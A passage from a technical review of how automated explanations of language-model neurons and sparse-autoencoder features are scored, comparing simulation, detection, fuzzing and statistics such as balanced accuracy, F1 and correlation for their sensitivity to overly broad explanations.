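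The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired the explanations with randomly chosen neurons as a baseline, F1 fell to zero. OpenAI's explanations therefore contained real information about their neurons, but they were wrong far more often than scores of 0.8 or higher might suggest. Within the sample, the original score did not predict accuracy, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range weakens the evidence.

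Recall was lower than precision, even though the score favours recall. This is probably because the audit counted any activation above zero as firing, which tends to lower recall and raise precision, while half of OpenAI's test excerpts were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. The precision figure is also limited because it gives equal weight to each phrase GPT-3.5 listed, however common or rare it is in ordinary text.

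The audit gives a similar example to the "stop" problem, in which a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If a share n of texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or about 5n when n is small. For n = 0.1%, that is 0.5%. If half of the test sentences contain "2001", as in a set written from the explanation, precision is 50%.

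Some of the errors pointed to better explanations. The neuron explained as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days that failed to activate it did not follow "on". Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly when the researchers replaced words such as "minor" with their opposites. They read 100 explanations with false negatives and found at least six where the neuron fired on an opposite. Most false negatives, however, involved a coherent but unrelated concept, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

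The wording of the explanations also made precision hard to judge. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Others name a general category and then a narrower one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If a neuron with that explanation ignores question marks, the explanation is either precise or too broad, depending on how one reads "specifically".

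Huang and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations of several neurons whether a text fitted an explanation. With 16 neurons whose explanations were similar to the one being tested, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Choosing neurons by their explanations therefore made little difference when the probe used 16 of them.

### Whether the explained neurons affect the output

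A neuron can fire on exactly the texts that its explanation describes without affecting what the model does with them. The same audit tested this by swapping activations between prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers would then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but with the chosen neurons set to their activations from the first prompt. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

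They ran such tests for six concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, with two tasks per concept. For each task, they made 256 pairs of prompts that the model could complete correctly. They ranked neurons by how confidently OpenAI's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, swapping these neurons' activations changed the output no more often than swapping those of the same number of random neurons. Neurons for numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept.

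This result is evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but it is weaker evidence about how accurately they describe when neurons fire. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the output, so even a perfectly explained neuron might fail this test.

### Later simulators

These results concern one model and explanations written in 2023. The original simulator soon became hard to reproduce, because OpenAI stopped giving outside users the GPT-4 token probabilities the simulator needs. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead. They selected neurons that OpenAI had given scores above 0.35, had GPT-4 write new explanations using OpenAI's original prompt, and got an average score of 0.23. Some of the drop probably comes from the weaker simulator, and some from selecting neurons with high scores, since high scores tend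 to fall on any retest.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2024) set out to describe all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including their negative activations. OpenAI's method needed a large model and a long prompt, so they fine-tuned a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a simulator that outputs an activation from 0 to 10 directly at each token. They trained it on real activations paired with randomly chosen descriptions. They then used it to pick the best description for each neuron in a new sample, and trained a second simulator on those descriptions. Describing and scoring every neuron cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

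Scores depended heavily on the simulator. On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with a larger Llama model that had only been prompted. A human expert's descriptions scored lower with both, averaging 0.55 and 0.34, but the expert wrote about three per neuron, while the automated descriptions were the best of 25 attempts. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that people would not recognise. For instance, if the descriptions in its training data were often too broad, it could learn to predict fewer firings than their wording implies, and the scores would then fail to reflect that breadth.

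Choi and colleagues trained a simulator, but this did not solve the problem of which texts to test on. They tested each description on 20 of the neuron's strongest excerpts and five random ones, which they included to penalise broad descriptions. A single false alarm on "stop" would lower the score to 0.98 with this mix, compared with 0.91 with OpenAI's. Choosing the best of 25 descriptions doesn't help if "the word 'stop'" and the correct explanation both score 1.0. After trying the descriptions in a tool for examining and steering the model, the team called for a score based on precision. Users who want to steer a model need to know about related contexts in which a neuron is not relevant.

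Later work has changed the explanations and the judges more than the use of correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses crowd workers to estimate correlation over a wider range of inputs than those that activate the neuron most strongly. *NeuronScope* (2026) repeatedly revises explanations of polysemantic neurons using feedback from the neurons' activations, and reports higher correlations than methods that write an explanation in one attempt. Such feedback can correct an explanation that is too broad, but the score will rise only if the test includes texts on which the broader version fails.

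### What simulation measures well

Simulation uses how strongly a unit fires, which a yes/no test ignores. Suppose the "stop" feature activated at 10 after "don't" and at 3 after "can't". An explanation that ignored the difference would score 0.90 on the ten excerpts, and one that described it could score 1.0.

Simulation scoring also tests whether an explanation identifies the right token. If "don't stop" and "can't stop" each take up three tokens and the feature fires only on the last, an explanation scores 0.57 if it leads the simulator to predict firing on all three. A test of whole passages would count the same explanation as correct. Vague descriptions therefore tend to score poorly in simulation. For one Llama neuron, Choi and colleagues' explainer produced the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, while a list of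 word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

Simulation takes more compute than asking one question about each passage because it predicts every token. But the high score it gives to "the word 'stop'" comes from the choice of excerpts. With the same simulator and formula, adding five excerpts that each contain an ordinary "stop" would lower that explanation's score from 1.0 to 0.71.

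## Detection and fuzzing

In simulation, a scorer predicts a feature's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues, at EleutherAI, replaced those predictions with yes/no questions. They reasoned that an SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so predicting its average nonzero activation wherever it should fire, and zero elsewhere, would account for most of its variance. Detection questions are about a whole passage, and fuzzing questions are about particular tokens within one.

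### A detection item

The scorer, usually Llama 3.1 70B, receives instructions, a few solved examples, an explanation and five passages in random order. It replies with a list of five ones and zeros, where 1 means that the passage has the property the explanation describes. One solved example uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Its five passages, shortened here, have these answers:

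| Passage | Answer |
|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and his boss | 1 |
| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington at a media day | 0 |
| Which videos are not eligible for ads | 0 |
| A line with Byron Bell at tackle and a guard | 1 |

The answers are not quite consistent. Defensive end, tackle and guard are all football positions other than tight end, but the answer key marks the passage about a defensive end as a non-match and the one about a tackle and a guard as a match. The word "specifically" causes the same problem here as in OpenAI's explanations.

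To build the test set, Paulo and colleagues sort the passages that activate a feature by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw ten passages from each. Weak activations therefore count as much as strong ones. For negatives, they add 100 passages drawn at random from those that do not activate the feature.

The score is the share of the 200 answers that are right. If the scorer accepts 70 of the 100 activating passages and wrongly accepts 10 of the 100 silent ones, it has 160 right answers and the score is 0.80. In terms of recall and the false-alarm rate:

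score = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and random explanations had a median score of 0.51. The first version of the test, which EleutherAI published in July 2024, had 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones. It used the same formula, balanced accuracy, so that the larger group would not dominate the score.

### A fuzzing item

In fuzzing, each passage has delimiters around some of its tokens, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. A single wrong mark makes the answer 0. The solved example for the same football explanation looks like this:

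| Passage | Marked tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and his boss | "tight end" | 1 |
| A warning about offensive line coaches | "about", "men" | 0 |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington at a media day | "defensive", "to the" | 0 |
| A remark about running backs and a defensive end | "running backs", "end" | 1 |
| A line with Byron Bell at tackle and a guard | "line", "tackle", "guard" | 1 |

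In the 2024 version of fuzzing, EleutherAI made both the right and the wrong items from passages where the feature fires. It drew seven passages from each decile. In five of them it marked the tokens where the feature fired, and in the other two it marked random tokens where the feature was silent. The number of wrong marks matched the average number of right ones. These wrong items test whether the explanation picks out the right tokens in a passage where the feature fires, but not whether the explanation also covers passages where it doesn't.

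EleutherAI found that its scorer "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", even though random tokens should be easy to reject and some would look odd enough to reject without the explanation. It suggested that the task might be too hard for the scorer. It also proposed harder incorrect examples, such as passages in which a synonym that does not activate the feature replaces the word that does. An explanation that named too broad a group of words would fail on those.

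### Why an explanation can pass fuzzing and fail detection

Fuzzing differs from detection in marking words in each passage for the scorer to judge. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 9B feature that their explainer interpreted as responding to verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. The feature activates on "is needed" in a sentence about the shopping software Magento, and on "is" in a sentence about correct syntax. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could see that the marked words were verbs of this kind. It scored only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Without the marks, the scorer rejected both of those passages and accepted others that don't activate the feature, such as a sentence saying that paying to prevent larger issues "is better in the long run". The explanation describes the tokens fairly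 well but hardly describes the contexts in which they activate the feature.

The "stop" example from the discussion of simulation shows the size of this effect. The feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", and one token in ten is a verb. Suppose the scorer applies the explanation "verbs" perfectly. In a fuzzing test with one mark per passage, it accepts every correct mark, because "stop" is a verb, and accepts a random wrong mark one time in ten, so the explanation scores 0.95. In a detection test, about 97% of 32-token passages contain at least one verb, so the scorer accepts nearly all the passages where the feature does not fire, and the score falls to 0.52.

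Detection has the opposite weakness. An explanation that describes the right passages but names the wrong token can score well, because the scorer never has to find the token. Fuzzing is also easier than simulation in this respect. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to say whether the marked text was a link, while the simulator had to decide which parts of the link would activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, because a disagreement between scores can show what is wrong with an explanation.

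### Embedding and surprisal scores

Paulo and colleagues also introduced two scores that don't ask a language model any questions. Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small, 400-million-parameter model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the score depends on whether the activating passages are closer to the explanation than the non-activating ones.

Surprisal scoring uses a language model's own predictions. If an explanation is good, reading it first should make an activating passage easier to predict. For each passage x and explanation z, the gain is:

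gain = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the passage, and z₀ is a stock description, "Various unrelated sentences". The gain should be larger for passages that activate the neuron than for those that don't.

Both methods rank the passages instead of sorting them into yes and no. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, so guessing again scores 0.5.

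Embedding scoring works poorly when a feature responds to a word rather than a subject. For example, one feature fires on "plus" in sentences about construction costs, potato bread and Wonder Woman. Its explanation, about conjunctions and logical operators, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because none of those sentences is about conjunctions.

### Cost and agreement with human ratings

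The yes/no tests are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at the prices of the time:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
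| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

All-at-once simulation is OpenAI's shortcut for running simulation in one pass, which the providers of the best closed models do not allow. Claude and Llama gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore think it is fairer to compare yes/no tests using Llama with simulation using Claude. By that comparison, detection is more than 50 times cheaper than simulation. Embedding scoring would cost about $50.

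To check the scores against human judgement, they had people rate 81 explanations on about 700 passages in total. The four-point scale ran from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. The rank correlations with these ratings were:

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
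| Embedding | 0.32 |

Fuzzing's lead over detection is uncertain because only 81 explanations were rated. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.55 to 0.79. The ratings also provide little information about precision. The top of the scale makes sense only for a passage in which some tokens activate the feature, and the rater judges whether the explanation covers that passage. If a feature activates only on "don't stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would still get a good rating on every passage containing "don't stop". Agreement with these ratings is therefore evidence that a score tracks recall.

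Fuzzing did worst in a later test of consistency. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. When they only reworded the explanations, this share was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on another for detection, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. They advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Detection was the most stable method overall, but it was unreliable for single features when they drew new activating passages (0.18 and 0.07). Their version of fuzzing scores individual tokens, so the result may not carry over fully to EleutherAI's version.

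### How the explainer's examples change the breadth of an explanation

Paulo and colleagues used detection and fuzzing to compare ways of choosing the passages that the explainer reads. They found that passages with the strongest activations lead to specific explanations that miss weaker activations, while passages drawn from the whole range of activation strengths lead to some explanations that are too broad.

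The explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when it was given only the passages that activated the feature most strongly. When it was given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it added zones, cushions, "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrower explanation scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93.

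For the other feature, the passages with the strongest activations led to an explanation about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. Passages from the whole range of activations led to an explanation about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation fits almost any English passage, and it scored 0.54.

Across several hundred features, the differences in the median scores were small:

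| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| A fixed number from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations written from passages sampled across the whole activation range score slightly higher on fuzzing and detection, partly because of how the researchers built the test. Its activating passages come equally from all ten deciles, and EleutherAI noted in 2024 that explanations should score higher when the explainer's passages resemble the test passages. The test also penalises the two kinds of error unequally. An explanation that misses weak activations loses points in several deciles, while one that is somewhat too broad loses points only if the random passages include something it wrongly covers. A researcher who chose a sampling method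 by these scores would therefore tend to choose broader explanations.

Testing only on the passages with the strongest activations would be worse, because it would completely hide the activations that an explanation misses. Paulo and colleagues criticise earlier work for using only a small part of the activation range to write and test explanations.

### How much detection reveals about precision

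Paulo and colleagues write that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes passages that don't activate the feature. It does measure both on its test set, but half of those passages activate the feature, and most of the others are easy to reject.

The table shows how much this matters for the "stop" feature, which fires in about one in 3,100 passages of 32 tokens. It gives the expected detection scores with 100 activating and 100 random silent passages, again assuming a perfect scorer. Precision and F1 are for ordinary passages.

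| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.999 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| verbs | 100% | 0.03% | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Detection reveals the flaw in "verbs", as it did for the explanation about prepositions and articles. It also penalises the explanation that leaves out "can't". But it usually misses the flaw in "the word 'stop'", because there is about a 75% chance that none of the 100 silent passages contains the word. Fuzzing would miss it too, since the wrong marks would almost never fall on another "stop".

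Precision calculated from the test answers would be just as misleading. For "the word 'stop'", it would average more than 99%, compared with 10% on ordinary text, because firing is about 1,500 times as common in the test. The test's 100 silent passages are also too few to correct for the firing rate. An explanation with full recall and one false alarm among them scores 0.995, but if its false-alarm rate really were 1%, its precision on ordinary text would be only 3%.

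Detection covers weak activations much better than OpenAI's simulation test and takes little enough compute to use on far more passages, but it mainly improves the measurement of recall. EleutherAI wrote in 2024 that detection and fuzzing share simulation's bias toward recall, and that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. Paulo and colleagues add in an appendix to their 2025 paper that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random non-activating passages seldom contain the token a feature responds to and cannot show whether that token's context matters. In their conclusion, they say that some of the scoring methods need refinement, "particularly in selecting non-activating examples".

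### How delphi and SAEBench choose silent passages

EleutherAI released its code as a library called delphi. Its standard example runs detection, using a class called RecallScorer, and the library now reports F1 and a table of right and wrong answers for each scorer. Delphi's documentation also describes an option for choosing harder negatives. A small embedding model turns the passages into vectors, and a similarity search finds silent passages close in meaning to the activating ones. With this option on, the explainer is also shown some of the silent passages, which makes it less likely to describe something they share with the activating ones. Because the option is not on by default, a score from delphi is hard to interpret unless users report which kind of negatives they used.

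Many comparisons of SAEs use a smaller test. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of eight evaluations, one of which is a version of detection. For each of 1,000 features, GPT-4o mini reads an explanation and 14 passages of 128 tokens, then lists the passages it expects to activate the feature. Two of the passages are the feature's strongest, two are sampled with more weight on strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of passages that the model classifies correctly.

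With ten random passages and four chosen for their activations, a scorer can do well by mostly answering no. If the feature does not activate on any of the random passages, a scorer that lists nothing gets 10 out of 14 right, a score of 0.71. One that recognises only the two strongest passages gets 0.86. By comparison, Chanin (2026) measured an average of 0.839 for an SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

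Extremely broad explanations do badly on this test, since one that covers every passage classifies only 4 of the 14 correctly. But the explanation "the word 'stop'" would still average 0.99, because there is only about an 11% chance that any of the ten random passages contains a "stop" on which the feature doesn't activate.

The average score over many features is repeatable, but this does not make the individual scores reliable. Chanin ran the test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.004. If each answer had an independent 84% chance of being right, a single feature's score on 14 passages would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, while the average over 1,000 features would have a standard deviation of about 0.003. Chanin also tested several SAEBench scores on artificial data with known features, but could not test this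 one that way because it needs real text.

Small differences in the prompt's wording also affect how broadly the judge reads an explanation. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to diffusion language models, uses a similar test and tells the judge not to be "overly specific". A judge that follows this instruction will accept more activating passages when an explanation is too narrow. It will also accept more non-activating passages, but this will seldom show up if those passages are chosen at random.

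The score's name can also be misleading. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes SAEBench's score as the "average precision" of the judge's predictions, but the paper's formula calculates the share of all answers that are correct. Correctly rejecting an irrelevant passage therefore raises the score, although it has no effect on precision.

Some researchers have begun to use different silent passages while keeping the question the same. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds a separate test with up to 50 silent passages on which a similar feature fires. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) follows delphi's format with 20 activating passages, ten on which the feature's activation is zero, and ten near misses on which its activation stays below the threshold for firing. The near misses test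 whether an explanation can separate strong activations from weak ones. They would show that the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad only if an ordinary "stop" activated the feature slightly.

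## Which summary statistics penalise a broad explanation

For the invented "stop" feature, the explanation "the word 'stop'" had an expected detection score of 0.999 with 100 random silent passages, although its precision on ordinary text is only 10%. Using a million silent passages would give the same expected score, because the nearly 3,000 false alarms would lower it by only about 0.001. Adding more test texts therefore doesn't help unless the statistic changes too. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 statistics to find out which ones fall when an explanation is too broad or too narrow.

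### One list for the unit and one for the explanation

The framework reduces an evaluation to two vectors. One holds the unit's activation on each test input, and the other holds a label for whether the explanation covers that input, given as a yes or no or as a probability. A statistic then measures how closely the two vectors match.

Oikarinen and colleagues fit 19 published evaluations into this framework. In OpenAI's simulation test, the labels are GPT-4's predicted activations and the statistic is the Pearson correlation. Detection also fits, with the scorer's yes/no answers as labels and balanced accuracy as the statistic. The source of the labels, the choice of inputs and the statistic can each vary separately, so researchers can test the statistic alone. Besides precision, recall, F1 and correlation, the main candidates are:

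- Intersection-over-union (IoU), which is TP / (TP + FP + FN). It ranks explanations in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).
- AUC, another name for AUROC, the chance that a random firing input ranks above a random silent one.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It ranks inputs by their labels, calculates precision and recall at every possible cut-off, and averages the precision over the whole range of recall.
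- Cosine similarity, which is correlation without first subtracting each list's average.
- Spearman correlation, which replaces every number with its rank. Anthropic used it to score SAE features.

### Deleting labels and adding them at random

Both checks start from a correct explanation and add errors to its labels. To imitate an explanation that is too narrow, Oikarinen and colleagues delete each positive label with probability one half. To imitate one that is too broad, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many positive labels. A useful statistic should fall in both cases. The researchers rescale every statistic to a 0 to 1 range, count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001, and pass a statistic if it falls for more than 90% of units.

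They ran the checks on eight groups of real units. Most were output neurons with a known meaning, such as an image classifier's neuron for one class or GPT-2's output for one of the 500 most common tokens. For hidden neurons, they treated the best-fitting label as correct. They also simulated ideal units that fire on exactly the labelled inputs. The table gives the share of real units for which each statistic fell.

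| Statistic | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% |
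| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed. Doubling the labels never lowers recall, because extra labels can only cover more of the inputs on which the unit fires.

The two Pearson correlation rows use the same formula on different inputs. For top-and-random sampling, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 at random. With an ideal unit, the score falls only if an extra label lands on one of the 25 random inputs. For a unit that fires on one input in 100, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, and the simulation gave 22.6%. For a unit that fires on one input in 1,000, the chance is 2.5%, and the simulation gave 2.7%.

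The 60.3% for real units averages two very different results. In the two groups of neurons for bird features, the score fell for 93% and 94% of units. Each of these features appears in at least 5% of the images. In the other six groups, the score fell for 45% to 51% of units, which is what chance would produce if each measurement used a fresh sample and the score rose as often as it fell. OpenAI's test was larger, so these percentages do not apply directly to its scores.

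### Why balanced accuracy and AUC fail for rare units

Suppose a unit has a firing rate of π, and its explanation covers every text on which it fires plus an equal number on which it is silent. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.5. The wrongly covered texts are a share π of all texts, and the silent texts are a share 1 − π, so the false-alarm rate is π / (1 − π). Balanced accuracy averages recall with 1 minus the false-alarm rate:

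balanced accuracy = 1 − π / (2(1 − π))

As π shrinks, this approaches 1. In F1 and IoU, which ignore true negatives, π cancels:

F1 = 2π / (2π + π) = 2/3

IoU = π / (π + π) = 1/2

| Firing rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.944 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

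With yes/no labels, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so it fails in the same way. A text that activates the neuron outranks every text that doesn't, except the few that the explanation wrongly covers, which count as ties.

When a unit fires rarely, balanced accuracy penalises narrow explanations much more than broad ones. An explanation that covers half of the firing texts and nothing else loses 0.25, whatever the firing rate. If the unit fires on one text in 1,000, an explanation that covers all the firing texts and an equal number of others loses only about 0.0005. An explanation with full recall would have to cover about 100 times as many texts as the unit fires on to lose even 0.05.

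Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the exact relation between balanced accuracy and correlation for yes/no data. If β is the share of all texts that the explanation covers, then:

correlation = (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × √(π(1 − π) / (β(1 − β)))

Balanced accuracy lacks the square root, which shrinks as the explanation of a rare unit covers more texts. In the one-in-1,000 example, β is 0.002 and the square root is 0.71. Chicco and colleagues give a more extreme case, a test that detects 99% of cases of a condition but also flags 5% of people without it. If about one person in 1,000 has the condition, the test's balanced accuracy is 0.97, but its correlation is 0.136 and its precision is 2%.

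### Neurons whose meaning is known

Checking that a statistic falls when an explanation gets worse is a weak test, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each statistic can pick out the right explanation from many candidates. They used units with known meanings, mostly output neurons, in ten settings. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation, more than a million pairs, and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores close to 0.

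Two of the settings show the effect of breadth directly. Both use the same image classifier and correct labels. The first has 1,000 neurons, one for each class, and 1,000 candidate explanations. The second adds 400 broader classes as units and as candidates.

| Statistic | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader classes | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
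| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

When no candidate explanation was broader than the true one, recall did as well as correlation. Recall became almost useless once broader candidates were included, because "animal" covers every image that activates a neuron for one breed of dog and so gets perfect recall. An evaluation without broader candidates can therefore make a poor statistic look reliable.

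Breadth does not explain the whole gap between 0.88 and 0.66. In the two GPT-2 settings, each candidate is a single token, so no candidate is a broader version of another. Yet top-and-random correlation scored only 0.67 and 0.77 there, while ordinary correlation scored at least 0.99. Top-and-random correlation probably does worse partly because it uses just 50 inputs.

The five statistics that passed the label checks also had the five highest averages. Precision, which failed the checks, averaged 0.80, close to F1. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden units that researchers usually want to explain.

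### Real categories in place of random labels

When a real explanation is too broad, the extra inputs it covers are related to the correct ones. For example, describing a neuron for one breed of dog as a "dog" neuron adds other dogs, which the neuron may partly respond to, rather than unrelated pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the check with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For each of the 1,000 image classes, they replaced the correct labels with those of the smallest category that contains the class.

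They call the results essentially identical, and the same statistics pass and fail. Correlation fell for 99.6% of neurons, F1 for 99.8% and recall for none. But the figures for some of the failing statistics changed substantially. Balanced accuracy fell for 64.5% of neurons, compared with 0% when the extra labels were random, and AUC fell for 52%, compared with 17%.

The likely reason is that many real categories more than double the number of images covered, so the score drops by more than the 0.001 that counts as a fall, though the drop can still be trivial. If a neuron detects one class perfectly, explaining the neuron with a category of ten equally common classes would lower balanced accuracy from 1 to 0.9955, although the explanation would be wrong about nine in ten of the images it covers.

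The 0.001 cut-off also affects the check with random labels. On one image classifier, balanced accuracy fell for nearly all neurons with a cut-off of 0.0001, for 23% with 0.001 and for 4% with 0.01. Correlation fell for 99.9% with all three cut-offs. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that the choice does not matter in principle, because balanced accuracy will fail at any cut-off for a unit that fires rarely enough, whereas F1 loses a third of its value at every firing rate.

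Cosine similarity passes both checks but can still fail when a constant is added to a neuron's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons for bird features. This doesn't change which images activate the neurons most, and the next layer could cancel it out. But cosine similarity's score for picking the right explanation dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, because it now matched every neuron with labels that apply to almost everything. None of the other statistics changed. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead, because it subtracts the average first.

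F1 and IoU have a different weakness, which is that they need a threshold to turn activations into yes or no. Oikarinen and colleagues think the information this loses explains why correlation outperformed both metrics. F1 averaged about 0.06 less than correlation, even with its threshold tuned on 5% of the neurons in each setting.

### The case for ignoring the firing rate

One argument for balanced accuracy and AUC is that class imbalance does not inflate them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes a fuzzing run stored on Neuronpedia with 20 activating examples and five non-activating ones. A scorer that accepted all 25 would have an accuracy of 0.8 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* makes a similar case for AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing whatever the mix of positives and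 negatives.

Scores that depend on the proportion of positives can mislead when classifiers are tested on datasets with different proportions. Chicco and colleagues compare a classifier that is right about 70% of positives and 70% of negatives with another that is right about 80% of each. The stronger one always has the higher correlation when both are tested on the same data. But if the weaker one is tested on a dataset with 50% positives and the stronger one on a dataset with 5%, the weaker one has the higher correlation, 0.4 against 0.3.

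Chicco and colleagues also point out that the share of positives in a test set is often arbitrary, and that statistics based on precision are then a poor guide to the population of interest. The share is arbitrary in most detection tests. For the one-in-1,000 unit and its doubled explanation, a test with equal numbers of firing and random silent passages would give an expected F1 of about 0.9995 and a correlation of about 0.999. Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 therefore does not help unless the test has the same mix as ordinary text or the calculation corrects for the difference.

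Balanced accuracy and AUC can penalise a broad explanation if the silent passages are hard enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports AUC, ranking passages by how strongly a scorer favours "yes" over "no". On random silent passages, AUC has the weakness described above. If the silent passages are instead ones where a similar feature fires, a broad explanation might wrongly cover half of them, and AUC would then drop to 0.75.

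*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the common claim that AUPRC is generally the better choice when positives are rare. It proves that AUC and AUPRC both subtract an average false-alarm rate from 1, but that AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of inputs that score above the same cut-off. In the one-in-1,000 example, the false-alarm rate is about 0.001. AUC subtracts half of that, about 0.0005, because of the ties. AUPRC divides the rate by 0.002, the share of texts the explanation covers, and so subtracts about 0.5.

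They think the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. AUC gives equal weight to every wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking, while AUPRC gives more weight to pairs near the top. They show that AUPRC's weighting can be unfair when the inputs are people from groups with different rates of disease. For explanations, however, the top of the ranking holds the texts that the explanation most clearly covers, and precision measures whether the unit fires on those texts.

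### Mistakes by the scorer

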